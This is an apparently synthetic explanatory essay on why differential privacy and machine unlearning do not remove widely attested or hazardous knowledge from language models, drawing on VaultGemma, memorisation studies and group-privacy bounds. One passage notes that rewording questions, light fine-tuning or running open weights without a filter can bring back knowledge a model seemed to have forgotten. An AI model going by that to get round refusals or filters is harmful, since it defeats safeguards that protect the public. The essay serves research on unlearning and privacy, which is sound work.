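# Why differential privacy does not remove widely attested or hazardous knowledge from AI models

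## Differential privacy, machine unlearning and hazardous knowledge

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation releases. Computer scientists devised it for databases such as a census, and engineers now also use it to train AI models. Researchers in machine unlearning, a newer field, try to turn a trained model into the one that would exist if some of its training data had never been there. The usual formal definition of success takes its inequality from differential privacy. Both ideas were developed mainly with personal data in mind. AI developers now also want unlearning to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and it is far from obvious that a guarantee designed for personal data would achieve this.

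### Differential privacy

Dwork and Smith (2009), in *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, trace differential privacy to a scenario in which a trusted curator, such as the US Census Bureau, holds sensitive answers from many people and wants to publish facts about the population without exposing any individual. The original hope was that access to the published statistics would never help anyone compromise an individual's privacy. That turned out to be impossible, as they illustrate with a parable. Suppose a database gives the average heights of various groups, and someone already knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can then work out her height from the database, even if she is not in it.

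So the founders of the field changed the comparison. They stopped asking what an adversary learns from the release and asked how much a person's risk changes when she joins or leaves the database. Let A be a randomised algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

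Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the algorithm's own randomness, not from chance in whose records were collected. If ε = ln 3, so that e^ε = 3, and δ is ignored, an outcome that has a 1% chance without your record has at most a 3% chance with it. Because D and D′ can swap places, it also has at least a third of a 1% chance. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover you, your presence in it barely affects the decision. Dwork and Smith had in mind ε values such as 0.01 or 0.1, or in some cases ln 2 or ln 3. The δ term is a small extra allowance. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) interprets ε as a cap on the information about an individual that anyone can extract, and δ as the probability that the cap fails.

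The US Census Bureau and large technology companies have used differential privacy, according to NIST, the American standards institute, which has also issued guidelines for judging vendors' claims about it. Any such claim depends heavily on the privacy unit, meaning what counts as one record. In Dwork and Smith's databases, each row holds one person's data, so the guarantee protects a person. Text from the web has no such rows. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The training pipeline packs short documents together into one sequence and splits long ones across several. It also includes some documents more than once, up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit.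 The guarantee therefore covers one sequence, so a person whose details appear in forty sequences gets only the weaker protection known as group privacy, in which ε grows with the number of records.

### Training a model privately

Ordinary training processes records in batches. For each record, it computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction to move the parameters to fit that record better. It then averages the gradients over the batch and adjusts the parameters slightly. Nothing in this procedure limits the size of a single record's gradient, so one unusual record can have a large effect on the model.

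The standard private version, set out by Abadi and colleagues in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), goes by the name DP-SGD. It makes two changes to each step. The algorithm clips every record's gradient: if the gradient's length exceeds a bound C, the algorithm shrinks it to length C. Then it adds random noise to the clipped gradients before updating the parameters. With learning rate η, batch size B and individual gradients gᵢ, a step is

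θ ← θ − (η / B) · [ Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + Z ], where Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in each coordinate.

Differentially private training has to clip each record's gradient separately. Engineers often clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, and clipping the average is then usually enough, but that would not limit any single record's share of the average. The noise scales with C because C is the most that one record can contribute, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, gives this as the reason the noise properly masks each example. VaultGemma was trained with an expected batch of about 518,000 sequences and a σ of about 0.61. One sequence could shift the sum of gradients by a length of at most C, while the noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation of about 0.61C.

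Each training step uses the data again and reveals a little more about it, so the privacy loss has to be added up across steps. Under the simplest rule, q steps with a privacy loss of ε each have a total loss of at most qε. VaultGemma's training took 100,000 steps, so a total of 2 under that rule would leave each step an ε of 0.00002, which would require a ruinous amount of noise. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant to calculate a tighter bound, and others have since refined it. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a loose analysis can give an ε too large to promise meaningful privacy, while better methods prove a value below 10 for the same algorithm.

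Even with good privacy accounting, the noise reduces accuracy. The VaultGemma team judged its model about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

### Machine unlearning

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an email one of them received from UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. Some participants had withdrawn, and Biobank told researchers to stop using their data. Researchers had by then trained thousands of models on Biobank data, and deleting rows from a database, though easy, does not change a model that has already learned from them.

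*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses the usual terms for this problem. The records to remove form the forget set, F, and those that stay form the retain set, R. Training from scratch on R alone produces the retrained reference, which is by construction unaffected by F. This retraining solves the problem, but for a large model it may take weeks and cost millions. An unlearning algorithm, U, starts from the existing model and is meant to produce much the same result at a lower cost.

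"Much the same place" needs a definition, and here differential privacy comes in. Training is random: a different starting point or a different order of batches gives slightly different weights, so even two honest retrainings on R will not match number for number. What one can compare is the distribution of models that each procedure tends to produce. Ginart and colleagues asked for the two distributions to be equal and suggested that a bound on their distance might do instead. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, took up the relaxed version and generalised it to long sequences of additions and deletions. In the form that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give for a single forget set, U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset D, forget set F and set S of possible models,

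Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[A(R) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ S] + δ.

Two procedures that satisfy these two inequalities are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. When ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a public competition, notes that the only known way to achieve exact unlearning in models like neural networks is to retrain all or part of the model.

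*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows why it is not enough for the unlearned weights to lie close to the retrained ones. Imagine a linear model in which each weight responds to exactly one training record and stays at zero if that record is absent. A deletion method that shrinks the weight to nearly zero produces a model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weight can tell from its nonzero value that the record was there. Indistinguishability rules this out because it requires that an observer who sees the finished model be almost unable to tell whether unlearning or retraining produced it.

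The new definition has the same form of inequality as differential privacy, and ε and δ play the same roles, but the quantities on each side are different.

| | Differential privacy | (ε, δ)-unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Left side | Train on D | Train on D, then run a deletion step |
| Right side | Train on D′, which differs by one record | Train on the retain set R |
| Records at issue | Any one record, which nobody has to name | A named forget set F |
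| When the work happens | During training, before any request | After training, in answer to a request |
| ε and δ | Bound the gap between the two sides | The same |

The right-hand side has variants. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, run the deletion step on both sides. They compare a model trained on D, after a request to delete F, with a model trained on R, after a request to delete nothing. They do this because comparing with plain training forces the training algorithm itself to be random, and so less accurate, even if no deletion request arrives.

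Differential privacy implies unlearning in the simplest case, where the request is to delete one record. If the training algorithm A is differentially private, the deletion step can return the model unchanged, because a model trained without that record would have looked nearly the same. Guo and colleagues make this point and add that unlearning does not imply privacy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and looks up the closest one, provides no privacy, but deleting a record from it is trivial and exact. Ginart and colleagues note that even an algorithm that openly publishes its whole dataset could support perfect deletion.

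Sekhari and colleagues also prove that, for convex problems, which exclude neural networks, an unlearning method can handle more deletions if it uses the forget set, the records to be deleted. With n records and d parameters, a method that relies on differential privacy alone can handle on the order of n/√d deletions before accuracy on new data suffers, while a method that uses the forget set can handle about n/d^(1/4). Ignoring constants, with a million records and 10,000 parameters, the first method could handle 10,000 deletions and the second 100,000.

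### From records to subjects

The word "unlearning" has since spread to a different kind of request. Triantafillou and colleagues list among its recent uses the removal of dangerous knowledge that could help a malicious actor develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. A general-purpose model learns from web pages, code and scientific articles, and then answers anyone who asks. A developer can train it to refuse certain questions or add a filter. But Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper against the loose use of the term "machine unlearning", point out that a filter leaves the weights unchanged, and that rewording a question or doing a little further training often brings back what a model seemed to have forgotten. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filter. If the model never had the knowledge, or truly lost it, no prompt could bring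 it out.

When people withdraw from Biobank, a clerk can look up their rows. A request to remove weapons knowledge does not identify any rows, so somebody has to decide what the subject includes. Yoon and colleagues give the example of bomb-making, where the choice is whether the model should lose only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry around them. WMDP, a widely used test that Li and colleagues published in 2024, does not require this decision. It consists of questions on biological, chemical and cyber security topics, and a lower score counts as success. That is a sensible thing to measure, but as Yoon and colleagues say, a lower score does not correspond to deleting any well-defined part of the training data.

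A more basic difficulty is that researchers who work on removal mostly start from a large model that someone else trained on data they cannot inspect. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the examples chosen for removal, called the forget set, may never have been in the training data. In that case, retraining without the forget set would produce the original model again, including its dangerous knowledge. They use "untraining" only for removing the influence of particular records, to distinguish it from removing what the records were about.

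How much the two come apart depends on support, the number of training records from which a model could learn a given fact or skill. That Paris is the capital of France appears in many thousands of documents, and a model could also piece it together from others that never state it outright. That a certain village library shuts at four on Wednesdays may appear on one web page and nowhere else. A measure due to Feldman (2020), which Triantafillou and colleagues use, makes the contrast precise. Written for a model that assigns labels to examples, the memorisation score of a training example is

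Pr[the model gets it right, trained with it] − Pr[the model gets it right, trained without it].

If the score were extended to statements of fact, any one page about Paris would score close to zero, since the model gets the answer right with or without that page. The library page would score close to one, provided the model learned the closing time. The paper's example of a high score is a photograph of a cat mislabelled as a chair, because a model will call it a chair only if that photograph, with that label, was in its training data.

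How much support a fact has in the training data depends on the privacy unit, which determines what counts as one record. VaultGemma's privacy accounting treats seven copies of the library page as seven records, while the librarian would count them as one page. Hazardous knowledge can also span a whole subject, from a detail that a single paper reports to ordinary science that fills textbooks. A developer who wants to remove it cares about what the model can do for a malicious user, however many records taught it. Differential privacy and (ε, δ)-unlearning both compare a model with another model whose training data differed by certain records, which leaves open what guarantee, if any, would certify that a model lacks knowledge of a subject.

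## Why differential privacy lets a model keep what many records support

### An aim that no useful release can meet

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a definition of disclosure that covers far more than differential privacy does. Under his definition, a disclosure occurs whenever published statistics let someone determine any characteristic of any person, such as income, more accurately than would be possible without them. This applies even if the person did not take part in the survey and the survey did not ask about income. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), which Dalenius helped to write, reprints the definition nearly word for word.

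The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology gives an example table that counts benefit recipients by county and age. One county has four recipients, all between 65 and 69, so anyone who knows that a neighbour there draws the benefit can learn her age to within five years. This is a disclosure under Dalenius's definition, and so is almost everything else that a statistical agency publishes. The committee recognised this and warned against demanding zero risk, because that would have ended a large proportion of the releases agencies were then making. Dalenius himself does not seem to have demanded zero risk. According to *Data Swapping Variations on a Theme by Dalenius and Reiss*, he and Reiss considered a release justified if the probability of compromising anyone's data was suitably small.

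Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, considered whether a database could meet a definition of privacy under which nothing about an individual can be learned from the database that could not be learned without it. She proved that no useful release can do this. Her proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that the release is useful, meaning that it answers some questions whose answers its readers could not have predicted. The second is that there is some sensitive fact about a person that an adversary is unlikely to guess from the release alone.

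1. Call the useful answers w. Because readers cannot predict w, it contains some randomness. A standard tool from cryptography, an extractor, takes w and a random seed and distils from them a string r of almost perfectly random bits, as long as the secret.
2. Someone who knows the data combines r with the secret bit by bit, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they match. If the secret is 1011 and r is 0110, the result is 1101.
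3. That person gives the adversary the result and the seed. On their own they are useless: r is almost random, so 1101 was about equally likely whatever the secret was.
4. The adversary reads the release, learns w, recomputes r from w and the seed, and reverses the combination to get 1011.

An adversary with the same hint but no access to the release sees only what looks like noise, so learning the secret depends on the release. In the height example, the average height of Lithuanian women corresponds to w, Terry Gross's height is the secret, and "two inches shorter than average" is the scrambled message.

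Adding noise to the release does not make the aim achievable. Dwork and Naor (2010) show this in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* by replacing the extractor with one that tolerates errors, so that anyone who learns a good enough approximation to w still recovers the same r. The attack would fail only if the release were too noisy to be useful, and they conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". They admit that the adversary is "arguably contrived", since it relies on a hint tailored to do damage, and they do not think that statisticians should give up on limiting disclosure.

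Cryptographers can achieve something similar for encrypted messages because, as Dwork explains, the recipient has a key that an eavesdropper lacks, so the message is useful only to the recipient. A published statistic has no key, so every reader gets the same information, and the economist who reads it to learn something may also be the adversary who reads it to do harm.

### What one record adds

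Dwork responded with differential privacy, which limits only how much difference one person's record makes. Harmful information about that person can still come out, but not because of their record. The limit is looser for groups, and Dwork expected it to fail for large ones, since "we specifically aim to disclose aggregate information about large groups". Preserving population-level knowledge was therefore a goal of differential privacy from its first paper.

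The usual example is a study linking smoking to cancer. In *Coupled-Worlds Privacy*, Bassily, Groce and colleagues (2013) point out that Dalenius's definition would prohibit a study from establishing this link, because anyone who reads the study learns something about every smoker they know. They start from the premise that learning about people in this way does not violate their privacy, because finding such links is the main purpose of many studies, and because it is strange to say that a study violated someone's privacy if the result would have been the same without her.

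Suppose an insurer puts a smoker's risk of lung cancer at 1% before a study of 10,000 people and at 15% after it. The study has disclosed a great deal about the smoker by Dalenius's definition. Under differential privacy, however, he has lost almost no privacy, even if he took part, because a study of the other 9,999 people would have led the insurer to about the same 15%. Differential privacy does not restrict such inferences about populations, though some later definitions of privacy do.

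This became a public argument in 2021, when the US Census Bureau was preparing to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy. In April, the Bureau released demonstration data from the new system. Kenny and colleagues used the data in a working paper on redistricting, partly to try to predict voters' race or ethnicity from their names and addresses. Their method combines two population statistics: how common a surname is in each ethnic group, and the ethnic makeup of the small area where the person lives. They built one predictor from 2010 census data with the Bureau's older protection, and two from versions of those data to which the Bureau had also applied differential privacy. They tested all three on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The predictions from the differentially private data appeared to be as accurate as the others, which Kenny and colleagues took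 as a sign that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

In their reply, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and seven colleagues (2021) accept the measurements but reject the conclusion. Anyone told that a 40-year-old Mr S smokes can infer that he has an elevated risk of cancer, but scientists established the link between smoking and cancer before he was born, so they cannot have violated his privacy. "To conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack", they write. Similarly, the ethnicity predictor relies on a statistical relationship between names, places and ethnicity, not on a voter's own census form, so its prediction may change if she moves across the country. Bun and colleagues took the study as confirmation that the protected data were still fit for use.

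The signatories were defending a technique that several of them had invented, and not everyone accepts their use of the word "privacy". In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang (2015) count it as a breach if someone can accurately infer Alice's HIV status from differentially private answers when she wants to keep it private, whether or not her record is in the data. The attack they analyse needs only two counts: how many people share Alice's known traits, such as her sex, occupation and education, and how many of those people have the sensitive trait. The adversary divides the second by the first.

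The system adds noise to both counts, and the amount of noise does not depend on their size. In a group of 1,000 people, 700 might have the trait. If the noise is scaled for a set of queries in which one person can change the answers by up to 25 in total, the typical error in each count at ε = 2 is around 12, so the adversary still gets a ratio close to 70%. At ε = 0.01 the noise is 200 times larger and hides the ratio equally well from the adversary and a legitimate analyst. After testing this on census extracts of 500,000 records, Han and Wang concluded that one cannot remove the inferences and keep the data useful, because both depend on the accuracy of the same answers.

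The two camps agree on what differential privacy does, but disagree about whether a person has a claim to privacy in what other people's records reveal about her. That disagreement is reasonable when the subject is HIV, but it hardly matters when the subject is how to build a weapon. A developer who wants to keep that knowledge out of a model needs to prevent the inference itself, and neither camp believes that differential privacy does this.

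### Causes and correlations

Several papers argued that the guarantee holds only if the records in a database are statistically independent, or only against an adversary who already knows every record but one. *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a blog post from CITP, a Princeton policy centre, made a similar criticism. Frank McSherry, who worked out the original definition with Dwork, disagreed in 2016 posts. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a course reading list, describes one of them as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. McSherry distinguished "secrets from you", such as your answer on a survey form, which differential privacy protects, from "secrets about you", such as your disease risk, which other people's data may reveal.

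Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, make this distinction precise with the example of a mother, Ada, and her son, Byron, who are each deciding whether to join a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so his answer carries information about her. If both take part, the result depends on two data points related to Ada's health, and she might wonder whether she gets only half the protection she was promised.

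Differential privacy limits the effect of changing a person's data point, but the same limit need not hold for changing the fact that the data point records. Suppose an experimenter altered only Ada's data point in the database. The probability of any given result would change by a factor of at most e^ε, however closely Ada and Byron are related, because the data point affects the result only through the private algorithm. If the experimenter could instead alter Ada's actual genes before Byron was born, his data point might change as well as hers, and the probability could change by a factor of up to e^(2ε). Tschantz and colleagues show that the limit for changing one data point holds without any assumption about independence. A record can be closely correlated with a result while having almost no effect on it, and they argue that people who thought the guarantee needed independence were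 looking for a limit on correlation in a definition that limits causation.

The same distinction applies to the facts that a language model learns. Paris being the capital of France led thousands of people to write thousands of pages that reflect this fact, much as Ada's genes lead to two data points. Altering one of those pages would barely change a differentially private model, but if Paris had never become the capital, nearly all of the pages would be different, and so would the model. The guarantee limits the effect of each page on the model, but it places no useful limit on the combined effect of thousands of pages that reflect the same fact.

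### Learning under the guarantee

Differential privacy permits a model to contain population-level knowledge, but this does not show that a private algorithm can acquire much of it. An algorithm that always outputs a blank page is perfectly private, as Dwork and Naor remark, but it learns nothing. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) found that, for a broad class of learning problems, privacy prevents very little learning.

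Their setting is a standard one in learning theory. A concept is a rule that labels examples, for instance as spam or not spam, and a concept class C is the list of rules that the learner may choose from. The learner sees n labelled examples drawn at random from a population. It should choose a rule whose error rate on the whole population is within α of the best rule in C, and it may fail to do so with probability at most β. If C is finite, a learner can do this with ε-differential privacy from a number of examples on the order of

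n ≈ (ln|C| + ln(1/β)) · max{ 1/(εα), 1/α² }.

The learner that achieves this counts the mistakes each rule makes on the examples, then picks a rule at random with probability proportional to its weight, exp(−ε × mistakes / 2). One record can change any rule's count of mistakes by at most one, which changes the rule's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of all the weights changes by no more than the same factor, so the probability of picking any given rule changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the privacy guarantee.

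The learner is also accurate, because a rule that makes t more mistakes than the best one is e^(εt/2) times less likely to be chosen. There are only |C| rules, so the probability of choosing any rule at least t mistakes worse than the best is at most |C| · e^(−εt/2). Setting t to about αn and requiring this probability to be below β gives the term with 1/(εα). The 1/α² term would be there without privacy too, because any learner generally needs about that many examples before mistakes on the sample reliably indicate mistakes in the population.

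Since the formula takes the larger of the two terms, privacy doesn't change the order of magnitude of the number of examples needed unless ε is smaller than α. With a million candidate rules, an α of 5 percentage points and a β of 1%, and ignoring constants, the learner needs about 7,400 examples at ε = 2, the same number as without privacy. At ε = 0.01, which is very strict, it needs about 37,000. A stricter guarantee can therefore increase the number of examples the learner needs, but with enough examples it still learns the same thing.

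This result has limits. Some infinite classes have no private learner, even though they are easy to learn without privacy. One example is the class of rules that answer "yes" to every number above a cut-off, which can be any real number. Alon, Livni and colleagues proved in 2019 that no differentially private algorithm can learn this class in general. A neural network with finite-precision parameters does belong to a finite class, but that class is too large for anyone to run a learner that scores every member. The finite-class theorem therefore shows that privacy and learning are compatible in principle, but it does not predict how well a particular training method will work. The practical evidence comes from systems such as VaultGemma, which learned a good deal of general knowledge under a strict privacy guarantee for each sequence, though less than a non-private model of the same size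 would have.

Dwork and Smith describe a similar result for estimating quantities. An estimator due to Smith works for the parameters of any "well behaved" statistical model, such as the mean of a bell curve. As the number of records grows, its average squared error approaches the best that any estimator could achieve, private or not, so the loss of accuracy becomes negligible. Its ε also shrinks towards zero, which makes the privacy guarantee stronger. This is easy to see with simple counts, where the noise only has to be large enough to hide one record, and one record is a smaller share of the total as the database grows.

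Differential privacy can make what a model learns more faithful to the population its records come from. Suppose the training records are a random sample of that population, and a model trained without one of them would get that record right with probability p. The record is a new example for that model. By the definition of differential privacy, training on the record can raise the probability to at most e^ε · p + δ. Averaged over all the records, this means that a model's accuracy on its training data cannot be much higher than its accuracy on new data, provided ε is small. At ε = 0.1, for instance, it can be at most about 10% higher in relative terms. Any success the model has must therefore come from patterns that also hold outside its training examples, rather than from memorising them.

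The same inequality limits rare facts much more tightly than common ones. The village library's closing time appears in one record. If a model trained without that record would guess the time correctly once in a thousand tries, then at ε = 2, ignoring δ, a model trained with it can be right at most 7.4 times in a thousand. In contrast, a model trained without one of the many pages that name the capital of France still gives the right answer nearly every time, so the calculated limit is above 100% and has no effect.

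### A rule that counts records

For example, an algorithm might have to decide whether to assert one fact, chosen before anyone looked at the data. It counts the records that support the fact, adds random noise to the count, and asserts the fact if the result is above 10. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The noise exceeds any positive number t with probability ½ · e^(−εt), and falls below −t with the same probability.

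The rule is ε-differentially private. Adding or removing one record changes the count by at most 1, which shifts the curve by at most 1 and changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. Comparing the noisy count with 10, or processing it in any other way, cannot weaken the guarantee.

If ε = 2 and one record supports the fact, the algorithm asserts it only if the noise exceeds 9, which happens with probability ½ · e^(−18), or about 8 in a billion. If 20 records support it, the algorithm misses it only if the noise is −10 or lower, which happens with probability ½ · e^(−20), or about 1 in a billion. The probability that the algorithm asserts the fact rises steeply between these two cases.

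| Records that support the fact | Probability that the algorithm asserts it |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in a billion |
| 1 | about 8 in a billion |
| 5 | about 2 in 100,000 |
| 8 | about 0.9% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 12 | about 99.1% |
| 20 | all but about 1 in a billion |

Up to a count of 10, each extra record multiplies the probability that the algorithm outputs the fact by e², or about 7.4, which is the most that the guarantee allows for a single record. Ten records together still raise that probability from near zero to one half, and ten more raise it to nearly one.

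A language model does not keep a tally of this kind, and it learns more than one fact. The rule can also be extended to many facts. Dwork shows that if each record falls into exactly one category, an algorithm can publish the counts for every category with the same noise that a single count would need, because one record can change only one of them. So if somebody lists a million facts in advance, and each record supports at most one, the rule works for the whole list at ε = 2, with an expected 0.001 or so unsupported facts passing the threshold. If a record could support up to five of the facts, the noise would have to be five times larger and the threshold higher, so a fact would need more records to pass.

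None of these calculations depends on the fact's content. If 20 records describe a step in making a weapon, the algorithm will output that step as reliably as it outputs that Paris is the capital of France. If only one record describes the step, the algorithm will almost certainly leave it out, just as it would the library's closing time.

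## Whether a stricter privacy guarantee could cover a whole subject

### Dangerous details that few documents contain

Some hazardous knowledge, such as a detail that makes a procedure work, might appear in only one thesis or forum post. Web text in general covers knowledge unevenly. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a steep power law in which most knowledge appears infrequently. If hazardous details follow the same pattern, private training would suppress many of them.

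Private training would limit the effect of those details without anyone having to find them first, because it limits the effect of every page. A filter removes only the pages that a person or a classifier recognises as dangerous. A malicious user who already knows the textbook science might be stuck without the missing details, so differential privacy is a plausible partial remedy, even though it leaves the widely known parts of a subject in place. How much it would achieve depends on how often hazardous details recur in training data, and evidence about web text in general is not enough to determine this.

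### What VaultGemma learned

According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, the model "essentially does not know" a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but it can generally provide a fact that appears in many.

*VaultGemma* also tested whether the model had memorised its training text. The test prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of that text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. A continuation counted as exact if every token matched, and as approximate if it differed by no more than 10%. The non-private Gemma models had all memorised a detectable share of their training text, but the test detected no memorisation in VaultGemma.

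This test probably missed the text that VaultGemma was most likely to have memorised, because a random sample of web text consists mostly of passages that occur once, and even ordinary models rarely memorise those. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) instead used about 14,500 passages of 100 tokens that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma reproduced the second half of the passage exactly for 7.6% of them. The rate was 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a non-private model of about the same size, and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which is twice as large but has a similar training recipe. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. In one example, it completed a cryptographic hash, a string of random-looking characters that a model could hardly work out from general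 patterns.

Google has not published VaultGemma's training data, so Diwan and colleagues could not check whether or how often these passages appeared in it. Still, one would expect their result from a guarantee that covers one sequence at a time. Private training seems to have reduced memorisation of repeated text by roughly 30%.

The difference is larger on tests of factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, VaultGemma scored 11.24, compared with 39.75 for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size. GPT-2 1.5B, a non-private model from 2019, scored 6.00. Most of the facts in TriviaQA are not rare, so these scores do not show that privacy removed the rare facts from VaultGemma and left the common ones, which is the result a developer worried about rare hazardous details would hope for.

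### How recall depends on support

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question in TriviaQA. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Most questions concerned facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in the Pile. These counts are rough, because only 33% of the documents in a sample they read contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. Even so, a fact with 100 or more relevant documents will usually have far more support than the single sequence that VaultGemma's guarantee covers.

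VaultGemma's training data is a different collection from the Pile, so its counts will differ. But facts rank similarly by frequency across large collections of text. Kandpal and colleagues compared five and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. VaultGemma's dataset is also much larger than the Pile, so a fact that is common in the Pile is probably common there too.

VaultGemma also scored lower than Gemma 3 1B on tests that do not depend on obscure facts. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the scores were 39.09 and 61.04. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, they were 51.78 and 71.34. The noise in private training evidently makes it harder to learn common patterns as well as rare facts. Part of the gap may be unrelated to privacy, since VaultGemma uses the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. The TriviaQA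 scores therefore do not show that private training selectively removes rare facts.

Non-private models also know less about rare facts than common ones. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM-176B answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 training documents were relevant, and above 55% when about 10,000 were. The questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, because people who could see the background text did best on them.

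To check whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. The second time, they left out every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the training data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had mostly failed to answer those too. Private training may therefore suppress many rare facts that a small model would not have learned from ordinary training anyway.

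Later studies also found that models recall frequent facts better. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts recall from early in training, across several languages. *LMEnt* (2025) concluded, however, that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns and forgets. The timing of a fact's first appearance in training may matter too.

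Model size changes how much support a fact needs. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. They then checked whether the references were real and scored their accuracy between 0 and 1. For 16 of the models, whose sizes are public, they fitted the formula

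quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula explained about 60% of the variation in quality. Because the terms for size and frequency add together, a larger model can recall a topic about as well as a smaller one does with less text on it.

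Rarity therefore protects a hazardous detail less as models grow, so a strict limit on each record's influence would matter more in a large model than in a small one. When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, nobody had shown that such a limit was practical for a large model. Google described VaultGemma, which has one billion parameters, as the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start.

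All these studies measure short factual answers or references. Kandpal and colleagues leave open whether other tasks depend on frequency in the same way, and building a weapon requires more than recalling one fact. They also found that models answer questions about rare facts much better when given a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. Private training does not stop a user from supplying a rare document, or a model with web access from finding one.

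### Extending the guarantee to several records

Group privacy follows from applying the limit for one record repeatedly. Suppose that k records support a fact, and let p_j be the probability that a model states the fact after training on j of them, with the rest of the data unchanged. The definition of differential privacy limits each added record:

p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ

p₂ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₀ + δ(1 + e^ε)

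Each further record multiplies everything so far by e^ε and adds another δ. After k records, the δ terms form a geometric series, so

p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With VaultGemma's published values, ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the limit loosens quickly as k grows. The table gives the highest probability the limit allows for the model stating each of three facts. The facts differ in how likely the model would be to state them if it had been trained without any of the k sequences.

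| Sequences that support the fact | Otherwise 1 in 1,000 | Otherwise 1 in a million | Otherwise never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74% | 7.4 in a million | about 1 in 9 billion |
| 2 | 5.5% | 0.005% | about 1 in a billion |
| 3 | 40% | 0.04% | about 7 in a billion |
| 4 | no limit | 0.3% | about 5 in 100 million |
| 6 | no limit | 16% | about 3 in a million |
| 7 | no limit | no limit | about 2 in 100,000 |
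| 12 | no limit | no limit | 46% |
| 13 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

For a fact the model would otherwise guess once in a thousand tries, the limit disappears at four sequences. At 13 or more sequences, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the published figures place no limit on any fact.

A single document could reach that number. A 10,000-token paper fills about ten of VaultGemma's 1,024-token sequences, so a detail stated in both the methods section and the discussion will probably appear in two different sequences. Google's pipeline included documents from most sources fewer than three times, but if it included this paper the maximum of seven times, the detail would appear in 14 sequences.

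This calculation uses only the two published numbers and would hold for any algorithm that satisfies them, so it understates the protection from Google's training method. In *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, Ganesh (2024) quotes an even looser formula in common use, with a δ term of k · e^(kε) · δ. Under that formula, VaultGemma's figures give no limit for groups of 11 or more sequences. Ganesh then derives a tighter result from the details of DP-SGD, the standard private training method. Each record has only a small chance of entering any given batch, so the members of a group rarely all contribute to the same training step.

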